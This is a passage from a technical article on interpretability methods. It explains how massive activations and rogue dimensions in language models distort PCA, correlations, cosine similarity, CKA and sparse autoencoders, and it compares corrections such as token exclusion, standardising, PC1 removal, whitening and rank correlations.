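| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

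The first position accounts for the whole effect in GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token. The formula implies that dropping that position removed about 50% of the extreme tokens' contribution in Pythia-1.4B and about 60% in Qwen-2.5-7B, far too little to change the PC1 share much.

The number of tokens with very large norms fits this explanation. First positions make up about 1.3% of these samples, which nearly matches the share of such tokens in GPT-2 but is less than half the share in Pythia-1.4B. So GPT-2 has about one extreme token per paragraph, while Pythia-1.4B has about two. It is unclear which later tokens are extreme, but delimiters are the obvious candidates.

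The Gemma result probably arose because the first array position often held padding instead of the BOS token. Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones to a common length, and if the padding goes in front of the text, the BOS token comes later. Judging by the token counts, only 50 of the 128 paragraphs reached the limit of 128 tokens, so dropping the first position would have removed the BOS token only from those. With the other 78 BOS tokens still in the sample, the formula predicts a PC1 share of 66.5%, almost exactly the measured value. When Delisle and Tan raised the limit to 512 tokens, which none of the paragraphs reached, dropping the first position did not change the share.

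### Why does Llama need its BOS token?

Without a BOS token, the position rule works less well in Llama-3.1-8B: PC1 keeps 91% of the variance, even though the spike moves to the first word of the text. By the formula, nearly a fifth of the extreme tokens' contribution comes from later positions. About 30 equally extreme tokens in a sample of 9,936 would be enough to produce that share. They must be ordinary words or punctuation, since dropping special tokens makes no further difference.

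Delisle and Tan do not give a cause, but Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, report a similar effect in Mistral-7B. They inserted a BOS token at different positions in a short text and recorded the activations in a middle layer. The first full stop had the massive activations when there was no BOS token, but when the text started with a BOS token, that token had them instead.

A BOS token may likewise keep later tokens from becoming extreme in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence is only indirect, because in the closely related Llama-3-8B the full stop in the example text was not extreme even without a BOS token. In any case, a tokenizer setting that few papers mention can determine whether the position rule works.

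### Why is position an unreliable guide?

In the Mistral example without a BOS token, dropping the first position would discard an ordinary word and keep the massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues listed the first token among Mistral-7B's extreme positions, but Oh and colleagues found no massive activations there. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position also varied with the random seed of the training run, so they locate it in each model by looking for the largest activations.

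Another problem is that dropping the first position does not remove every massive activation in Llama 2 7B. When a sequence starts with a BOS token, the spike occurs there instead of on the first word, but the first full stop still has a spike too. Suppose the full stop carries the smaller pair of the model's four massive activations, 802 and 477, and all dimensions have unit variance on ordinary tokens. PC1 would then still have about 62% of the variance after researchers drop the first position from sequences of 128 tokens.

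Packing makes position an even less reliable guide to which tokens are extreme. To avoid padding, researchers often join several documents into one long sequence, with a special token between them, so most documents start partway through the sequence. Oh and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a BOS token has massive activations wherever it appears. A sequence of ten documents, each with its own BOS token, could therefore contain ten extreme tokens, and the position rule would remove only one. In Llama 2, a BOS token placed later in the text did not become extreme. Dropping special tokens would solve the problem in Llama-3-8B and discard only a few harmless tokens in Llama 2.

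However, special tokens don't always explain the concentration of variance in packed text. Delisle and Tan ran Pythia-160M on documents joined with EOS tokens into contexts of 2,049 tokens. Dropping the 22 EOS tokens from a sample of 100,000 tokens lowered PC1's share of the variance only from 33.0% to 31.6%.

Context length also affects the results after tokens are excluded. Without the first position, PC1 explained 80% of the variance in Pythia-160M when the text was split into chunks of 128 tokens, but 55% with chunks of 512. The share of total variance that a publicly released autoencoder for this model left unexplained rose from 2.4% at 128 tokens to 11.9% at 2,049, although its error outside PC1 fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

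The PC1 share depends on the actual length of the sequences, but a paper may state only the upper limit. Raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens for the Wikipedia paragraphs lowered GPT-2's PC1 share by only one percentage point, because most paragraphs were short and their average length rose from just 77 to 100 tokens.

### Filtering by norm

You can use a norm filter without knowing where the extreme tokens are. *Qwen-Scope* gives no cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on activations from Qwen3-8B, in contexts of 128 tokens. The table shows the PC1 share after each filter.

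| Layer | All tokens | Cutoff 5× | Cutoff 10× | Cutoff 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 74.9% |

Wherever the filter worked, it removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or roughly one per context. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same share of tokens and gave the same result. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removed almost no tokens because most of the spikes there were less than 20 times as long as the median vector. A cutoff that works in one layer may therefore fail in another layer of the same model.

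The filter also changes the measured quality of the *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders. At layer 18, the version with 50 active features left 22.5% of the total variance unexplained on all tokens and 32.9% on the filtered ones. The unfiltered score is better even though the reconstruction outside PC1 is much worse. The squared error there was about 21 times the variance on all tokens, compared with 34% of the variance after filtering.

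### What does a filter cost?

To see what happens to the excluded tokens, Delisle and Tan trained their own autoencoders with and without tokens whose centred norm was more than ten times the median. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with standard training to the result with filtered training. An error above 100% is worse than predicting the mean activation for every token. The last column gives the model's prediction loss (in nats per token) when the reconstructions replace its activations.

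| Model | Error outside PC1, tokens below the cutoff | Total error, all tokens | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% → 13.4% | 0.43% → 353% | 4.11 → 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% → 22.8% | 0.91% → 8.0% | 3.20 → 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% → 34.3% | 0.04% → 31.5% | 2.50 → 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% → 19.5% | 4.4% → 644% | 3.04 → 3.77 |

Filtering barely improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens and worsened it in Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders reconstructed the excluded tokens very poorly. Many attention heads use those tokens as sinks, so these errors also worsen predictions at later positions.

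Researchers who only want a correlation or a spectrum avoid this problem because they don't feed anything back into the model, though their estimates don't apply to the tokens they left out. Even with autoencoders, excluding tokens only from the evaluation can be enough. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of GPT-2's importance ranking, without retraining, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%.

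### When does exclusion change the question?

Dropping a token whose vector is nearly the same in every text loses little information about the text. An experiment by Delisle and Tan helps identify such cases. They replaced each token's coordinate along PC1 with the average for its position and let the model continue. The prediction loss stayed at 2.600 in Llama-3.1-8B and rose only from 3.929 to 3.933 in GPT-2, so position determines nearly all the information these models use from PC1. Dropping the first position also works in these models.

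In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.578 to 4.437. Some of the model's extreme values evidently depend on the text, perhaps on where the first delimiter falls. Excluding the tokens with these values still gives a valid estimate for the remaining tokens, but which tokens are excluded then depends on the text.

First tokens can also follow a different pattern from later ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of the PC1 coordinate has a rank correlation of −0.62 with token frequency at the first position and about 0.55 at later positions. A pooled estimate describes neither group well, so it makes sense to analyse the two groups separately.

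In Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or newline has extreme activations, so dropping every delimiter would mostly discard ordinary punctuation. It could also hide a real connection between neurons. Suppose two otherwise unrelated neurons detect newlines, which make up 2% of the tokens, and both rise by five standard deviations there. Their correlation is 0.33 with the newlines included and zero without them.

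Filtering out tokens by norm carries a similar risk when there is no clear gap between the norms of ordinary and extreme tokens. Any cutoff then removes the upper end of normal variation, and the result depends on which cutoff is chosen.

### How to check a layer

A researcher can test for these problems by plotting the norm of each token's activation vector against the token's position and labelling the longest vectors with their tokens. The plot should use the same activations as the analysis. The neurons that write the spike into the residual stream have extreme activations before the spike appears there, so a researcher correlating those neurons could miss the extreme tokens by filtering on the vectors that enter the layer.

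If the plot shows a clear gap, the cutoff belongs inside it. One can then recompute the covariance matrix without the tokens above the cutoff and compare the PC1 share and participation ratio with the original values. Halving and doubling the cutoff shows whether the result is stable. If PC1 remains dominant, a high kurtosis along it suggests that some extreme tokens remain.

A paper should then report both spectra, the exclusion rule, and the share of tokens removed. Readers also need to know the actual sequence lengths, whether the tokenizer added a BOS token, and how the researchers packed or padded the text.

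## What do centring, standardising and whitening correct?

Excluding extreme tokens requires a rule for finding them. Many researchers instead keep every token and rescale the activation matrix before analysing it. The common rescaling methods differ in which statistics they change and which they leave unchanged.

| Operation | Correlation between two neurons | Covariance spectrum | Cosine between two tokens |
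|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each column's mean | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Standardise each column | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Divide each token by its norm | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |
| Delete some columns | Unchanged for the columns kept | Changes | Changes |
| Remove the first principal component | Changes | Loses its largest eigenvalue, otherwise unchanged | Changes |
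| Whiten | All become zero | All eigenvalues become equal | Changes |

An operation can't repair a statistic that it leaves unchanged, so half of these are useless against a false correlation between two neurons.

### Centring

Computing covariance or correlation already subtracts the column means, so centring the data first doesn't change either. Centring does change cosine similarity, because the average dot product of two random rows equals the squared length of the mean row, and centring reduces that to zero.

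A fall in the average cosine is weak evidence that a correction has worked. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, represents each paper by one vector from a language model. It subtracts the mean, removes the first principal component and standardises each dimension, after which the median cosine between two papers falls from 0.833 to −0.010. The study attributes the drop to removing the component, but that component explained only 9.6% of the variance, so centring alone probably produced most of the drop.

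When some tokens carry spikes, the mean is a poor centre. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of the tokens are shifted by about 220 times an ordinary token's typical distance from the mean, so they pull the pooled mean $0.019 \times 220 \approx 4.2$ typical distances away from the ordinary tokens. After centring, every ordinary token contains this offset, and the token's own deviation makes up only $1/(1+4.2^2) \approx 5\%$ of its squared length. Two unrelated ordinary tokens would then have a cosine of about 0.95.

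Delisle and Tan's reconstruction errors on ordinary tokens can be used to check the calculation above. Almost none of the error lies along PC1, so the total error divided by the error outside PC1 gives the share of squared length outside PC1. This share is 5% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 56% in Pythia-1.4B and 69% in GPT-2, close to the predicted 5%, 57% and 70%. Anyone who compares centred tokens in such a layer should subtract the mean of the ordinary tokens instead.

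### Standardising

Standardising subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both steps are special cases of replacing $x$ by $ax+b$ with a positive $a$. For two columns $x$ and $y$ and positive $a$ and $a'$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(ax+b,\;a'y+b') = aa'\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y), \qquad \mathrm{sd}(ax+b)=a\,\mathrm{sd}(x), \qquad \mathrm{sd}(a'y+b')=a'\,\mathrm{sd}(y),$$

$$r(ax+b,\;a'y+b') = \frac{aa'\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{a\,\mathrm{sd}(x)\;a'\,\mathrm{sd}(y)} = r(x,y).$$

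Two unrelated neurons with a false correlation of 0.91 still have that correlation after standardising, and the extreme token is still 30 standard deviations from the mean.

Standardising turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. This fully corrects an outlier dimension that merely has a large spread on all tokens. For spikes, the result depends on how many dimensions share the shift. The earlier example has 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions with variance 1, and shifting one token in 128 by a length of 727 makes PC1 account for 50% of the variance. If the whole shift lies in one dimension, standardising cuts the PC1 share to 0.02%. If the shift is spread evenly, at about 11 per dimension, every pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.5 and the PC1 share stays at 50%.

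Even in the successful case, standardising shrinks the ordinary variation in the affected dimension. That single dimension had a standard deviation of 64, nearly all of it due to the spikes. Dividing by 64 leaves ordinary tokens with a standard deviation of about 0.016 there, compared with 1 in the other dimensions, so the dimension contributes almost nothing to comparisons between ordinary tokens.

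### Dividing each token by its norm

RMSNorm rescales every token to the same length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

They leave out the learned scale, which the next weight matrix can absorb. It multiplies each column by a constant, so it doesn't change the size of any correlation between columns, although a negative constant can flip its sign.

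The division does affect correlations, because it shrinks extreme tokens far more than ordinary ones. If a token in a model with 4,096 dimensions has two equally extreme values and almost nothing elsewhere, each ends up at about $\sqrt{4{,}096/2} \approx 45$. Suppose that these two dimensions are unrelated on ordinary tokens, where they have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. In the two-group model, the variance added by the spikes is

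$$s = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{d}{2},$$

and the false correlation is $s/(1+s)$. With one extreme token in a thousand, $s$ is about 2.05 and the correlation about 0.67. The original spike could have been 500 or 50,000, since its size no longer matters.

This limit gets looser as models get wider. At the same contamination fraction, the correlation would be 0.28 with 768 dimensions and 0.80 with 8,192. The correlation also falls as the input gets longer. With 4,096 dimensions, it would be 0.94 in sequences of 128 tokens and 0.33 in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

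The division helps the covariance spectrum much more, because it gives all tokens the same squared length. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens then contributes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total squared length. In sequences of 128 tokens, one extreme token per sequence contributes 0.8% of that total. The spectrum of normalised activations could therefore show no dominant component even when the correlations for the two dimensions that carry the spike are badly wrong.

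Normalisation works poorly after centring on a contaminated mean. When training sparse autoencoders, Delisle and Tan centred the activations, subtracted each token's mean over its coordinates and divided by the norm. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of the variance outside PC1 that the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 32.3% to 47.4%. The likely reason is the offset that ordinary tokens share. It makes up about 95% of an ordinary token's squared length, so normalising makes these tokens nearly identical.

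### The case of cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 how much such choices can matter. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions and 12 layers. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model in inputs of 128 tokens, then used 500,000 random pairs of tokens to calculate how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity.

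A dimension with a large constant value could raise every cosine without changing how pairs rank by similarity, so they also removed the dimensions that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines ($r^2$) the rest explained. The table shows one late layer per model and, for comparison, Word2Vec, an older set of fixed word vectors.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Contribution of top dimension | $r^2$ without top dimension | $r^2$ without top three |
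|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the later layers, one to five of the 768 dimensions largely determined which tokens appeared similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions". The most extreme is dimension 667 in XLNet's last layer, where it has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2, the top dimension appears to add a nearly constant amount, because the remaining dimensions still explain 82% of the variation.

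Many of the rogue dimensions respond to position or punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens at other positions. This looks like the effect of massive activations, but first tokens can't explain all of the similarity between random pairs, because with inputs of 128 tokens only about one pair in 16,000 consists of two first tokens.

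They then tested whether the models rely on the dimensions that dominate the cosine. In each of the last four layers, they set one dimension at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted distribution over words. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosine and its effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

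This finding doesn't hold for all newer models, some of which depend heavily on their outlier dimensions or massive activations. A dimension's influence on cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the model.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and checked the similarities of 4,577 word pairs against human ratings.

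- Standardising worked best. It improved agreement with the ratings in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT.
- Removing the mean and the top seven principal components generally helped, but it failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of components gave a significant improvement.
- Removing only the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the variance of the rogue dimensions was exceptionally high.
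- Replacing the values in each vector by their ranks within that vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardising did.

After correction, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. Earlier studies had concluded that word meaning degrades towards the end of these networks, but this result suggests that rogue dimensions had only hidden that meaning. The ranks here are taken across the dimensions of one token, which is different from ranking one neuron's activations across tokens.

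He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, test whether models treat idioms such as "eager beaver" like their synonyms. One of their measures uses the similarity to random expressions as its zero point. They note that their measures do not directly address rogue dimensions. Changing the zero point can remove a constant offset, but a rogue dimension can still determine which pairs score higher.

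### Removing the top components

The method with seven components comes from Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, who developed it for fixed word vectors. They subtract the mean $\mu$ and then remove the projections onto the first $D$ principal components $u_1, \ldots, u_D$, which in terms of the centred vector $\tilde{x} = x - \mu$ is

$$x' = \tilde{x} - \sum_{i=1}^{D}(u_i\cdot\tilde{x})\,u_i.$$

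Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb is to remove about $D = d/100$ components from vectors of $d$ dimensions. Removing two or three components from 300-dimensional vectors made similarities match human ratings better on 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a few points. They also found that the first two components encode word frequency to a considerable degree, so the method suits questions about meaning but would damage a study of frequency.

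For spikes that share a single direction $\delta$, removing one component is enough to repair the spectrum. For correlations between individual dimensions, though, the removal can create a new error. Suppose that PC1 lies exactly along $\delta$, and that all dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance on ordinary tokens. If $u_i$ is the $i$th coordinate of the unit vector along $\delta$, the correlation after removal is

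$$r_{ij} = \frac{-u_i u_j}{\sqrt{(1-u_i^2)(1-u_j^2)}}.$$

If $k$ dimensions share the shift equally, this correlation is $-1/(k-1)$. With ten dimensions it is −0.11, which may be tolerable. With two, the unrelated dimensions that had a correlation of 0.91 because of the spikes now have a correlation of −1, since removing one direction from a plane leaves a single line. This is a realistic risk in the residual stream, where massive activations typically occupy only a few dimensions. It should matter much less where the shift is spread over thousands of neurons.

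Delisle and Tan applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They subtracted each activation's projection onto PC1, trained the autoencoder on what remained, and added the projection back before the activation re-entered the model, so the model kept the signal that its attention sinks need. The table shows how many of the 50 most important features recurred in a second training run. The last column uses the standard autoencoder but leaves out of the ranking any features whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01.

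| Model | Standard | PC1 removed | Standard, features along PC1 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The last column has perhaps the most useful result for people who already have an autoencoder, which is that leaving out between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features works about as well as retraining. Neither method makes the autoencoder as a whole much more reproducible. In GPT-2, the share of all features that recur fell slightly after PC1 removal, from 46.6% to 44.3%.

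Two controls support the explanation that PC1 itself causes the problem. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised recurrence among the top 50 from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave 74–90%, with no clear trend. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders, autoencoders that rebuild two sets of activations at once. Removing a random direction from each set left recurrence at 1–3%, whereas removing PC1 raised it to 83–93%. Removing PC1 doesn't help where it isn't dominant. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, removing it changed recurrence from 96% to 92%.

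Features that recur could still be useless, so Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. They never succeeded in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B with the standard ranking, but removing PC1 raised the success rate to 7.1% and 37.5% respectively. The correction evidently finds features that have more influence on the model's preference, although the success rate in Qwen-2.5-7B was only 2.0%.

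### Whitening

Whitening rotates the centred data onto its principal components and divides each by its standard deviation. If the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues, then

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

The covariance matrix of the whitened vector $z$ is the identity, whatever the original data looked like. The coordinates of $z$ are therefore uncorrelated, and its participation ratio equals $d$. Whitening can't help estimate correlations or count directions, because it erases that information from the data. It prepares data for other tasks, such as comparing tokens or training an autoencoder.

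Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) used whitening for document search in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*. Their system scores a document by the cosines between its BERT token vectors and the query's. Whitening the vectors lowered the average cosine from about 0.22 to between 0.009 and 0.016 on three datasets. Centring should account for much of that drop, so the search results are better evidence for whitening. A standard measure of ranking quality rose from 0.590 to 0.630 on the largest dataset, and by about 5% on the other two.

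Whitening can amplify noise in directions with small eigenvalues. Suppose every direction contains noise with a variance of 0.01. This noise is negligible in a direction with a total variance of 100, but it makes up 91% of the variance in a direction with a total variance of 0.011. Whitening gives both directions a variance of 1, so the second now contributes as much as the first.

Sampling error makes this worse. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, estimated the covariance matrix of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions from 32,768 tokens. Even if all the true eigenvalues were 1 and the tokens were independent, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.54 to 1.60, according to random matrix theory. Whitening with these estimates would give some directions about three times the variance of others on new text. Tokens from the same passage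 are not independent, so the real spread is probably larger.

The usual protection is to add a constant $\kappa$ to each eigenvalue and divide by $\sqrt{\lambda_i+\kappa}$. A direction then ends up with the variance

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

This is close to 1 when $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\kappa$ and close to $\lambda_i/\kappa$ when $\lambda_i$ is much smaller, so weak directions stay weak. Sarawatula and Klindt add a small constant only to keep the calculation stable. Delisle and Tan set $\kappa$ to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, which is not negligible compared with the other eigenvalues when PC1 is dominant.

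In Qwen-2.5-7B, the total variance outside PC1 is only about 0.12% of the largest eigenvalue, so at most a dozen of the other 3,583 directions can have eigenvalues above $\kappa$. Regularised whitening shrinks PC1 and those few directions but leaves the relative sizes of nearly all the others unchanged. In this model, it is close to a gentler form of PC1 removal. The table compares the methods by the share of variance outside PC1 that the autoencoders left unexplained, measured on all tokens.

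| Model | Standard | PC1 removed | Each token normalised | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.9% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 47.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.0% |

The corrections make a large difference only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 is most dominant. There, whitening and PC1 removal both lowered the model's prediction loss from 2.505 to 2.465, but total error fell by 38% with PC1 removal and rose to 2.4 times the standard value with whitening. About three quarters of the whitened autoencoder's error lies along PC1. During training, whitening gave PC1 no more weight than any other strong direction, and undoing the whitening enlarges the errors along it.

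One version of GPT-2 training only divided each centred token by its norm. Its error outside PC1 was 13.8%, almost the same as that of the version in the table, which also subtracts the mean over coordinates.

Sarawatula and Klindt found a similar trade-off in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained 40 pairs of autoencoders, with and without whitening, and tested how accurately a single feature could be used to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Whitening raised accuracy from about 76% to 81%, while explained variance fell by about four percentage points. They suggest the autoencoders used part of their capacity on noisy directions. On two tests of whether features separate related concepts, one type of autoencoder improved greatly and the other showed no significant change. The drop in explained variance is hard to interpret because the score includes PC1, which may account for some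 of the loss.

### Deleting dimensions

The bluntest correction is to drop the dimensions with the highest variance. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, did this in a study of how typos and altered words affect GPT-2. They recorded activations for the original text and the altered text and compared them with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1 for two whole activation matrices. If $A$ and $B$ are the two matrices after centring, then

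$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Before computing the score in each layer, they deleted the five dimensions with the highest variance on the original text from both matrices.

There is good reason to correct for outliers when using CKA, because it squares covariances and a shared spike can overwhelm it. In the earlier example, one token in 128 has a shift of length 1,000 and the 4,096 dimensions otherwise have variance 1. Two sets of activations that share only this spike, and are unrelated on all other tokens, have a CKA of 0.9997. When only one set contains outliers, CKA is too low instead. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that large enough changes to 2% of the data points push CKA close to zero, although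 the other 98% are identical.

Both errors come from extreme rows, and deleting columns is an indirect way to deal with them. Chan and colleagues cite Davari and colleagues for CKA's sensitivity to outlier dimensions, but according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), that work showed a sensitivity to shifting a subset of the examples. Deleting dimensions helps only if the shift lies almost entirely in the deleted dimensions. In the example above, the two unrelated sets would still have a CKA of 0.59 after the deletion even if the five deleted dimensions held 99% of the shift's squared length. Chan and colleagues give no CKA values without the deletion, so its effect on their results is unknown.

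The variance that the deletion discards depends on the model and layer. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance in individual dimensions on prompts cut to 100 tokens. The top five dimensions held 19% of the total on average, ranging from 4% to 31% across models. There is little to correct at the low end of that range, but at the high end the discarded variance may include both spikes and information about the text, and we can't tell the two apart from the variance alone.

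Deleting these dimensions could affect Chan and colleagues' results. One of their alterations replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, most of which are rare. In the last layer of several newer models, outlier dimensions help predict frequent tokens. If GPT-2's outlier dimensions do the same, some of the deleted dimensions could respond strongly to this alteration, and the CKA score would understate how much the representation changed.

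## What do rank correlations gain and lose?

Ranking limits the effect of spikes without a rule for finding them, whereas standardising leaves each spike as many standard deviations from the mean as before. If we replace a neuron's activations on a million tokens with their ranks, the largest becomes 1,000,000 and the next largest 999,999, however far apart they were. Ranking also discards most of what distinguishes a neuron that fires rarely but strongly.

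### Spearman and Kendall

Spearman's correlation, usually written ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Because $\rho$ already stands for the correlation on ordinary tokens, the formulas below use $r_S$. If $R_t$ and $S_t$ are the ranks of token $t$ on the two neurons,

$$r_S = \frac{\sum_t (R_t-\bar R)(S_t-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (R_t-\bar R)^2\;\sum_t (S_t-\bar S)^2}}.$$

Kendall's τ compares tokens two at a time. It is the share of token pairs that both neurons put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

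$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{t<u}\mathrm{sign}(x_t-x_u)\,\mathrm{sign}(y_t-y_u).$$

In the four-token example at the start, Spearman's correlation is 0.6, the same as Pearson's, because the activations are evenly spaced. Kendall's τ is 0.33, because four of the six token pairs are in the same order for both neurons.

In the two-group model, suppose that both neurons spike on the same fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens and are otherwise unrelated. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The extreme tokens fill the top $\varepsilon$ of both columns, with an average rank of $1-\varepsilon/2$, while the ordinary tokens average $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. The gap is exactly one half, so the covariance of the ranks is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/4$. Evenly spread ranks have a variance of $1/12$, and therefore

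$$r_S = 3\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \tau = 2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

The rank correlation no longer depends on the size of the spike. The table repeats the three earlier examples, with one extreme token in a thousand, shifts of 100, and normally distributed activations on the other tokens.

| Correlation on ordinary tokens | Shifts of A and B | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
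| 0 | 100 and 100 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 100 and 0 | 0.24 | 0.784 | 0.589 |
| 0.8 | 100 and −100 | −0.84 | 0.781 | 0.587 |

Without any spikes, the last two rows would have a Spearman correlation of 0.786 and a Kendall correlation of 0.590, so the spikes change these values very little. Even in sequences of 128 tokens, where Pearson's false correlation is 0.99, Spearman's is only 0.02.

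Croux and Dehon derive how strongly a single observation can influence each estimate in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*. After conversion to the Pearson scale, and for a true correlation of 0.8, their formulas limit the influence of any token to 5.1 for Spearman and 3.0 for Kendall. Pearson's correlation has no such limit, and the token at (10, −10) in the earlier example had an influence of −180. Rank correlations are less precise on clean, normally distributed data, but their efficiency stays above 70%, so they need at most about 43% more tokens than Pearson's correlation for the same precision. This matters little when tokens are plentiful.

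Rank correlations give much less protection when extreme tokens are common. Croux and Dehon simulated samples of 200 points with a true correlation of 0.8 and placed some of the points at (5, −5). The typical errors below are square roots of their reported mean squared errors.

| Share of outliers | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
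| 5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

A dataset of short prompts can easily reach these levels, because one extreme first token in a prompt of 20 tokens is already 5%.

### Converting ranks to a Pearson scale

A Kendall correlation of 0.59 and a Pearson correlation of 0.8 can describe the same data, so the raw numbers are not comparable. Liu, Han and colleagues (2012), in *The Nonparanormal Skeptic*, use two classical formulas to convert them:

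$$\hat\rho = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{6}\,r_S\right), \qquad \hat\rho = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\tau\right).$$

Their definition of the Kendall estimator has an extra factor of 2 in front of the sine. *Multivariate Analysis of Nonparametric Estimates of Large Correlation Matrices* (Mitra and Zhang, 2014) gives the correct definition. The conversion changes Kendall's τ a great deal but changes Spearman's correlation by less than 0.02.

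Both formulas assume a Gaussian copula, which means that some increasing function of each neuron's activation, possibly a different one for each neuron, would make the activations jointly normal. The converted value estimates the Pearson correlation of those transformed activations. Increasing functions don't change ranks, so we can compute the estimate without knowing the functions. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Limiting spectral distribution of large dimensional Spearman's rank correlation matrices*, illustrate this with the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. An increasing function turns each Cauchy column into a normal one without changing any ranks.

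A converted matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which would mean negative variance along some direction, because the conversion applies the sine to each entry separately. The raw matrices can't have negative eigenvalues, since Wu and Wang write the Spearman matrix as $R^{\top}R/n$, where $R$ contains the standardised ranks, and the Kendall matrix as an average of outer products of sign vectors with themselves. If three neurons have activations (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) on three tokens, every pair has a Spearman correlation of −0.5, and the matrix has eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The conversion changes each −0.5 to −0.518, which lowers the smallest eigenvalue to −0.035.

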